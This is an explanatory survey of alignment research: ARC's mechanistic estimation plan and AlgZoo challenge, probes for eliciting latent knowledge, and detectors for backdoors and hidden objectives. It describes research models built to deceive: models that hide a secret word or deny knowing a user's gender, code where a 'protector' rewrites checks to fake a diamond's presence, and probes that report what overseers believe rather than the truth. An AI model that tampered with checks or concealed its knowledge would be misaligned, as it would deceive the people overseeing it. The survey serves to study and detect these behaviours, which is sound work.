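Every network has random weights before training, so ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights. ARC doesn't yet have a method for this.

The algorithm for random networks assumes that activations nearly follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from that curve. Training can make much more complicated departures important. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and Z = XY. Each pair is uncorrelated, yet the product of all three is always 1. An estimator that tracks only pairs would estimate the average of that product as 0. The same kind of pattern could involve five neurons, and a layer of 256 contains about 8.8 billion groups of five, so the advice would have to identify the groups that matter.

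ARC has made some progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. The advice can hold the correlations this problem requires, but they have to be put into an infinite sum. As of November 2025, ARC could approximate that sum only when the hidden layer was extremely large compared with the input.

More generally, the advice could describe a random process that would typically produce weights like the trained ones. The estimator could then treat the trained network as a random draw from that process. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm would be a complete description, but running it would mean repeating the training. ARC suggests supplementing it with longer descriptions that take less time to run. ARC admits that it doesn't fully understand a single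 non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Its test cases now include a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo.

Real data is another obstacle, because no analysis of a model's weights can show how often people ask it for homework help. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, because nobody has optimised the outside world to look safe. ARC would then calculate mechanistically how the model responds to the inferred distribution. It has spent little time on this part of the plan.

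If the method worked on trained networks, developers could use it for mechanistic training, adjusting the weights to reduce an estimated loss instead of the loss on sampled inputs. A one-in-a-billion event has about a 90% chance of never appearing among 100 million training examples, so ordinary training would probably not account for it, however harmful it was, but a good estimate of the loss would. In a small demonstration, ARC trained one MLP this way to imitate another of a different width. This did no better than ordinary training, but it showed that the procedure can run.

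### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first, a form of the no-coincidence principle, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When physicists simulate billiard balls and find more of them on one side of the table than they expected, they can eventually work out why. Nobody can explain in this way the rate at which a language model solves randomly generated maths problems, but Christiano thinks the model differs from the billiard balls only in complexity. He considers this bet very likely to succeed.

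The second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. If gradient descent can find a network that solves maths problems, a similar search should find the explanation with a comparable amount of computation. ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for this bet involves an explaining algorithm that monitors training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, safety would double the computing time needed for training. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

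In 2025, Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, put the chance at roughly zero. He doubted the first bet, partly because of the Hadamard conjecture. It holds that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason for it to be true.

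Matolcsi objected mainly to the second bet. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its computation to rediscover gravity, which the model never learned. There are endless facts of this kind, so the search could use far more computation than training did and still miss the fact that reveals deception. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search towards the facts that matter.

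One reply was that gradient descent already makes such choices. It learns that "Obama" follows "Barack" without deriving it, and a well-designed search for explanations might make the same choices in parallel. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find a model that performs well, while the explanation also has to expose scheming, even when doing so doesn't help explain the model's performance.

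In 2026, Christiano answered with ARC's newer plan to explain everything the network computes. ARC wants one body of advice, about as large as the network, that records all the structure training has put there, rather than a separate explanation for each behaviour. The estimator would work out unimportant details only when they were needed to answer a question, so nobody would have to decide in advance which behaviours to explain. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to include.

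This answers the complaint that ARC had no rule for directing its search. The second bet remains untested, because ARC can't yet produce such advice for networks in which training has changed every layer. Matolcsi had said it would give him hope if a single method could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks.

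## Explaining tiny trained networks in full

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of small trained networks to test whether anybody could explain one completely. *AlgZoo* presents them as a challenge to ambitious interpretability. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned one of four kinds of simple algorithmic task. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

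ARC thinks ambitious researchers have spent too little time fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a method that can't explain a model with a few hundred parameters has little chance of explaining a language model completely.

### What ARC counts as full understanding

Training pushes a network towards a low loss, so ARC treats an explanation of the network as a mechanistic estimate of that loss. For AlgZoo, ARC uses accuracy instead, which is closely related. If a network has to choose among ten positions, estimating its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights already counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one.

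ARC tests estimates in two ways. The practical test is whether an estimate is as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The harder test uses surprise accounting, which adds the bits in an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the network. For example, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained network, training supplied about 40 bits of selection.

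An estimate for a single network could be close by luck. ARC therefore adds enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, and averages the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be a better test, but it takes more compute.

### Ten parameters

The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update the same few neurons after each:

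h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

Here h lists the neurons' activations, x is the next number, and W and u are weights. The activations start at zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The numbers are independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons, A and B, and reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to a hand-built version that is always right, in which the neurons end up as

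A = ReLU(y − x), B = ReLU(x − y).

The score for the first position is A − B and the score for the second is B − A. Given 3 and then 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the network picks the position of the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Rescaling its neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, makes the input weights exactly +1 and −1. When x is positive, the neurons are then

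A = ReLU(y − ax), B = ReLU(cx − y), with a ≤ 1 ≤ c.

When x is negative, two other weights replace a and c. The one in A is now at least 1, and the one in B is at most 1. The second position's score minus the first's is Δ = qB − pA, where p and q are positive. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x is larger than y, and negative whenever y is larger.

For each sign of x, either only A is active, only B is active, or both are. This divides the input plane into six regions, and within each one Δ is a linear function of x and y. If only A is active, Δ is negative, and the limits on the weights guarantee that y is larger than x. If only B is active, Δ is positive and x is larger. The network therefore makes no mistakes in these four regions.

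Mistakes are possible only where both neurons are active. For positive x,

Δ = q(cx − y) − p(y − ax) = (qc + pa)x − (p + q)y.

This has the right sign everywhere if the two coefficients, qc + pa and p + q, are equal. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, and the same is true for negative x. The network therefore switches its answer not at the line y = x but at a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 2⁻¹¹. The angle between the two lines is half that, in radians. There is one such sliver for positive x and one for negative x, so together they take up an angle of 2⁻¹¹ out of a full circle of 2π. Since every direction is equally likely for these inputs, the error rate is about

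2⁻¹¹ / 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000,

which is very close to the rate ARC measured. The estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

Alignment Research Center counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
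| Which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the two regions with both active | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Each near-match adds 11 bits because it would happen by chance about once in 2¹¹ tries. The calculation is then essentially exact, so almost no surprise remains. The comparisons in the third row seem redundant because they follow from the sizes in the second, but removing them would lower the total to 36 bits without affecting the argument. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure that selection separately, so "full understanding" is a reasonable judgement here rather than a proved result.

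### Thirty-two parameters

ARC calls the region-by-region check "brute force" and would not accept it for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Sixteen neurons updated ten times have 2¹⁶⁰ possible patterns of activity. Most never occur, but the regions that do could easily outnumber the roughly 14,000 bits in the network's 432 32-bit weights. An explanation that used one bit for each region would then contain more surprise than the weights have bits, and training can't have applied that much selection. The check would also take longer than sampling.

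The network with 32 parameters has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC considered even this network too deep for a purely brute-force explanation, so the analysis also uses approximate symmetries, which George Robinson and Jacob Hilton describe in working notes listed in *AlgZoo*.

Symmetry reduces the work of explaining the hand-built network with two neurons. Changing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of A and B, so the three regions where x is negative mirror the three where it is positive, and checking three regions is enough. In a trained network, the matching weights are only roughly equal. Treating them as equal saves computation and avoids counting the same surprise twice, but it introduces a small error.

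Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. ARC could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than in the smaller case. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

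The next network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC turned to ordinary circuit analysis and looked for features. Five of the neurons, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, form a circuit that receives little from the rest of the network. After rescaling, they follow these rules approximately, where x is the number just read and the values on the right are those from the step before:

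N2 ← ReLU(N2 + N4)

N4 ← ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

N6 ← ReLU(N2 − x)

N7 ← ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

N1 ← ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

If the rules held exactly, reading 3, 7, 5 and 2 would produce these activations:

| Number read | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

N2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and N4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, or zero if every number so far is negative. N7 holds that maximum minus the latest number.

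N6 and N1 measure the same shortfall with one earlier number left out. In the last row, N6 leaves out the 5, and the maximum is still 7. N1 leaves out the 7, so the maximum drops to 5 and the shortfall shrinks from 5 to 3. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. This makes these "leave-one-out" maxima useful for the task. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of them with 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time.

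This is a good result by the usual standards of circuit analysis. The features have clear meanings, the weights show how the network computes them, and a reconstruction based on them works. But ARC couldn't use it to adequately estimate the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are harder to read, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. The rules above are also approximate, and their errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others.

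The features help explain the network's correct answers, but they are hard to use for estimating its accuracy, which depends on how often it is wrong. Sampling estimates the accuracy directly. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that is as accurate with the same amount of computation. It would regard success on this network, or on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, as a major breakthrough, and expects this to require combining feature analysis with symmetry-based case checking in a largely automatic way.

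### Attempts by other researchers

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first studied N1, N6, N7 and N8, and found a simple formula for the signals they receive from the previous step:

a(δ)M + b(δ)max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the time since the largest appeared. Each neuron has its own a and b. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in these signals, though nearer 95% for some subsets. It fits ARC's account of N1, N6 and N7, in which the signal is the largest number so far or, when a neuron leaves that number out, the second-largest. The reader acknowledged understanding only part of how the weights produce this pattern, and not knowing how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

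Martin Keane looked at the whole network and found that almost every ablation hurt its accuracy badly, so the five readable neurons don't perform the task alone. Setting every input except the largest two to zero raised the accuracy to 100%. With the smaller numbers removed, Keane found that the network's state moves along a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

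Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Hilton wrote that this would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, but that Keane seemed to be getting close.

Keane replied with a calculation based on which neurons are active at each step. Once that pattern is known, we know whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, and the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy has its own matrix. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores, and when it comes second, one direction accounts for 87–93%. This description is much simpler than one of 16 interacting neurons, but Keane was unsure whether it met ARC's request and did not give an accuracy estimate to compare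 with sampling.

The calculation follows only the two largest numbers. In Keane's experiment, the network was always right when it received only those two, so an accuracy estimate based on this calculation alone would be 100%. The 4.7% of mistakes must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers, which the calculation leaves out.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's post of summer 2026, made a stronger claim, reporting that a tool called ATLAS computes the exact accuracy of several AlgZoo networks from their weights. The code is private, and an AI model wrote the summary the commenter posted. For the ten-parameter network, the summary gives an error rate of 1 in 12,915, which agrees with ARC's analysis. For the 432-parameter network, it gives an accuracy of 0.953019. According to the summary, random sampling produced exactly the same figure.

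That agreement is a reason for doubt. A sampled accuracy near 95% is typically reliable to the sixth decimal place only after about 45 billion runs. Two independent calculations would normally differ at an earlier decimal place. But sorting the mistakes in one sample into categories and adding them up would always reproduce the sample's total. According to the summary, the error is a sum over cases in which two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close to separate. Without the code, nobody can tell whether ATLAS deduced how common those cases are or counted them.

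In the same discussion, someone replying on ARC's behalf said that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us" and that ARC can't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks". This presumably refers to methods that could scale up, since ARC had already analysed the smallest networks by hand. ARC's prize contest that year doesn't address this problem, because its networks had random weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the AlgZoo challenge.

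### A readable description or a deduced number

Most challenges in circuit analysis set a different task. In Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), one of a monthly series of puzzles, contestants received two small transformers that find the largest number in a list and had to work out each one's algorithm. Both models are 100% accurate, so a correct description of the algorithm doesn't need to explain any mistakes.

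Programs can also produce readable descriptions of networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and automatically converted what the networks had learned into Python code. The method solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve. People can read, test and reuse such code. But a short program that correctly finds the second-largest number would not explain the 432-parameter network in ARC's sense, because it would not reproduce the network's mistakes.

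Some networks may not implement a neat algorithm. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes an earlier contest in which researchers had to recover both a transformer's mechanism and the function its trainer had used to label the data. They worked out the mechanism but not the function, and argued that the network had never learned that function. If they had been judged only on finding a tidy function, they would have failed, even though they could explain how the network worked.

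The main advantage of deducing a number from an explanation is that doing so exposes gaps in the explanation. ARC had named features, weights that explained them and a working reconstruction, but could not explain why the accuracy was 95.3% and not 80% or 99%. Deduced numbers also let researchers compare two explanations directly, using sampling as a common baseline. The summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that matching sampling could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied to practical value.

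However, an estimate covers only the quantity someone chose to estimate. The figure of 95.3% doesn't show that the smaller inputs cause the mistakes, which Keane discovered and which would help anyone who wanted to improve the network or predict when it will fail. A good estimator could have confirmed this by estimating the accuracy with the smaller inputs set to zero, but someone would first have had to think of doing that. Readable features help people come up with such questions. ARC also used them to design a network that makes about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained one, although it needs more neurons.

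A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what ARC's kind of explanation would look like for a chess program. ARC replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games out. It should also help find positions where the program fails, and give a lower chance of winning when the program isn't trying to win, though the word "trying" would never appear in its output. Nobody could use the explanation to teach a person the rules of chess. Someone could extract the rules only by asking a precise question whose answer was those rules.

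## Experiments on reading a model's knowledge from its activations

Researchers have not yet fully explained even a network with 432 parameters, so a complete explanation of a language model is a distant prospect. The researchers who studied ELK in language models, most of them outside ARC, look for a pattern in a model's activations that gives the true answer to a question, without trying to explain the rest of the computation. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

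### Contrast-consistent search

In ARC's vault example, training doesn't rule out the human simulator because its answers match the labels that people supply. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that truth is logically consistent, so a probe might find it by searching the activations for something with the same consistency.

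Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions. "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations for each. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

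[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, which is why the second term, the confidence loss, penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

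Swapping every answer leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS separates the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues made limited use of labels to pick the assignment with the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one of the answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The more interesting test for ELK began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, to induce the model to answer wrongly too. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence comes from a single model.

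### Any prominent feature will do

In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns argued that methods that don't use labels scale better and might recover beliefs that no human holds. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss isn't specific to knowledge.

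Their proof applies to any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, where h is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible CCS loss, even when h has nothing to do with truth. This doesn't prove that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it by adding distractions to the prompts.

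Farquhar and colleagues first appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at identifying whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead distinguished the two words perfectly. Next, they inserted a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes' outputs matched her opinion. They acknowledge that in this experiment the probes may only be detecting whether "positive" or "negative" occurs twice.

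The third experiment is harder to explain away. In the prompt, Alice classified texts correctly unless they were about companies. She misclassified those on purpose because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler methods that don't use labels stayed accurate here, though they had failed in the first two experiments.

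A probe that reports what Alice would say is a small human simulator, and CCS cannot reject it, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. ARC had proposed asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent, while CCS checks only that they are. Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's suggestion that a model would contain few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, so the list could be long. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same weakness: once the averaging step has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", CCS assumes that the next most prominent feature is knowledge.

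### Models trained to err on cue

A supervised probe avoids this ambiguity on questions that people can answer, but it has to generalise to the ones they can't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this generalisation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error when "Bob" appears. In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

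Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. During training, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model is about to give" always coincide, so the labels fit both equally well. On Bob's prompts the two come apart. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing), and converted this into a share of the truth gap:

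share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor is one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a stricter test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor scored 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79.

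| Probe, easy Alice to hard Bob | Uses labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 69% |
| CCS | No | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all the questions | No | 15% |

The last row undercuts the main argument for CCS. A method without labels ought to benefit from training on questions that people can't answer, but here that training made CCS much worse. CCS was also sensitive to prompt style. When Mallen and colleagues varied the style for one model, the share for CCS fell from 67% to −1%, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely copied the model's output. Labelled probes on the later layers sometimes did, and the researchers had to choose an earlier layer to avoid this.

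These experiments distinguish what a model represents as true from what it outputs, which would help catch a lying model, but they don't reproduce ARC's choice between reporters. A probe that always gave Bob's answers would have failed in training because Alice's labels differ from his, whereas in ARC's problem the human simulator matches every training label. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to answer correctly as Alice, which may have made the truth easier to find. Models can't be trained this way on facts that no human knows.

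### A vault written in Python

Redwood Research came closer to the original thought experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The researchers generated short Python programs in which the vault is a list containing a Diamond object, and code for a "protector" and a "robber" acts on it. Three measurements check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness stays behind, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always pass. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive because all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

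A language model learns to predict the measurements from the code. The task is then to turn the model into a detector that separates fake positives from real ones. The researchers have 5,000 trusted programs, too simple for any tampering to succeed, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. The detector never receives the true labels for the untrusted programs.

Roger and colleagues' most reliable technique uses failed tampering. If the three measurements disagree, something has interfered with them, so the researchers train a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, hoping it will also recognise successful tampering. Christiano helped devise this technique, which relies on the same intuition as ARC's later idea about half-finished cover-ups. He also helped with exclusion fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive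 but leaves out the untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for treating a fake positive as real.

Exclusion fine-tuning reached an AUROC (the chance of ranking a real positive above a fake one) of 0.89 on the diamond programs. A simplified version reached 0.90, so the researchers doubt their explanation of why the method works. Exclusion fine-tuning failed on the other three datasets. The tampering probe did best on two of them, one containing stories about an AI that either earns a profit or fakes one, and the other containing rules for editing text. The last dataset is about detecting whether programs that pass their tests are correct, and no technique beat the simplest baselines on it. The paper is inconsistent about how close the diamond results came to those of a probe trained on the true labels, but Redwood's summary, *Benchmarks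 for measurement tampering detection*, reports that no technique came close.

In one variant especially relevant to ELK, Roger and colleagues added a line to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the tampering probe failed. They suspect that it had learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether tampering had occurred. If so, the probe acted like ELK's human simulator even though all its training labels were correct. Training the whole model on the task from scratch, instead of only a probe, raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions. But the researchers could detect the failure and the repair only because they had held back the true labels for scoring.

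This experiment tests ARC's distinction better than the others here, though it is artificial. Replacing the Python keywords with random letters hardly changed the results, which suggests that the detectors relied more on patterns in the generated data than on an understanding of code. A reviewer of Redwood's summary doubted that people could build several independent measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI to do.

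### Secrets that a model keeps

By 2025, research had moved from true-or-false questions to secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever stating it, then recovered the word both with and without access to the activations. Their larger study that October, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two more kinds of model with a secret: one that follows an encoded instruction without disclosing it, and one that tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing the gender. A smaller language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret.

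Some of the auditor's clues came from the model's activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped there, and sparse autoencoders list the active features. Both improved the auditor's guesses, and a plain list of words helped more than written descriptions of features. The most effective method, which didn't require access to the activations, was to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but it worked less well for the secret word.

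Internal methods may find nothing when a model refuses a direct question, because the model can refuse without representing the secret in its activations. Narrow training can also make these methods unrealistically effective. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of the models only on material related to the secret, which heavily biased the activations towards it. They fixed this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

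The researchers planted the secrets, so they could check every guess. Such models are good for practising how to detect concealment, but they don't test for a human simulator. The secrets are things anyone would recognise, like the word "gold", and the set-up includes no mistaken human belief that the auditor could report instead of the model's knowledge.

### Describing activations in words

The newest methods train a language model to act much like ARC's reporter. *Activation Oracles* fine-tunes a copy of the model under study to answer questions about activations. The researchers give the copy a question and a row of placeholder symbols, then add the rescaled activations at the placeholders' positions. The copy trains on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and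 guessing the text that came before or after.

The researchers tested the oracles on Cywiński and colleagues' secret-keeping models, whose activations were not used in training. The oracle identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals, and the secret word 21% of the time, against 4%. The researchers also taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. On open-weight models, it named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it did so 35% of the time. These details were never in the prompt, so the oracle can't have been repeating the input.

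An activation oracle is often wrong, however, and training doesn't teach it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping those that agree should remove random guesses, but it wouldn't filter out a human simulator, which would give the same answer every time. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

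ARC's original objection still applies, because a human simulator would fit the oracles' training answers just as well. The tests on secrets show that oracles can report things absent from the text, but not what they would report where the model's knowledge conflicts with human belief. *Split Personality Training* (2026) moves the reporter inside the model, as a second persona with direct access to the model's states, but that change alone doesn't determine whether the persona reports what the model knows or what humans would believe.

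Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, not directly for descriptions that people agree with. ARC's counterexample to a similar entry in its prize contest applies here too, since a description could hide a code in details that people can't check, allowing an accurate reconstruction even if the description is false as English. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions sometimes contain false claims and vary with the layer. It also reports that editing a description and feeding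 the result back changed the model's output in some examples, so at least part of the text carries information that the model uses.

### How little of this uses circuits

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but not how the network computed it or uses it. The secret-keeping study borrowed sparse autoencoders from mechanistic interpretability, but only as a source of hints. *Activation Oracles* states that its question-and-answer format gives up the ability to trace a mechanism or test a hypothesis by intervening on one.

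*MechELK* (2026) is a rare attempt to combine latent-knowledge research with mechanistic interpretability. It uses sparse autoencoder features and activation patching to find where a model stores a piece of knowledge, tests whether that representation causally affects the output, and then adjusts the activations to elicit the knowledge. It reports success in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive, but calculating that figure requires knowing the right answers. Patching doesn't remove this requirement. It can show that a representation affects the output, but in a model trained to please people, a representation of what people believe would also affect the output.

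## Experiments on finding backdoors and hidden objectives

A detector can be useful without reporting what a model believes, because it may be enough to flag an input or a whole model for people to investigate. Researchers have worked on two versions of this task in language models. In the first, a detector receives an input and decides whether it triggers abnormal behaviour. In the second, an auditor receives only the model and has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. Christiano expected the second version, which provides no triggering input, to be much harder. In almost every experiment, the researchers planted the misbehaviour themselves.

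### Anomaly detection on quirky models

The most direct test of ARC's proposal is in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI. The paper reuses the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. A detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, then must pick out Bob's questions from a mixture of hard questions from both.

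In the original datasets, a detector could succeed just by recognizing that the name wasn't "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore trained the models on 16 names that go with correct answers and 16 that go with errors, and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. The one detector compared on both versions performed the same or worse with the extra names on all but one task.

Each detector combines a feature of the model with a scoring rule. The simplest feature is the list of activations in a layer, and a standard rule for scoring it is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

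d² = (a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ),

where a is the new activation, μ is the average on trusted inputs and Σ records how trusted activations vary together. If they typically vary by 10 units along some direction, a shift of 5 is unremarkable. Along a direction where they vary by 1, the same shift is extreme. Another rule, the local outlier factor, checks whether the new activation lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do.

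Johnston and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoder features, the effect of rewording the question, and an estimate of how much each attention head influences the answer. The attention-head estimate is the closest to circuit analysis because it concerns what the parts of the network do, not only which patterns appear in them.

The results are AUROCs, here the chance that a detector ranks one of Bob's questions as more anomalous than one of Alice's. Among detectors trained only on trusted data, the best averaged 0.85 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. When detectors could also study the unlabelled test questions, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

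| Task | Mistral: average detector (best) | Llama: average detector (best) |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
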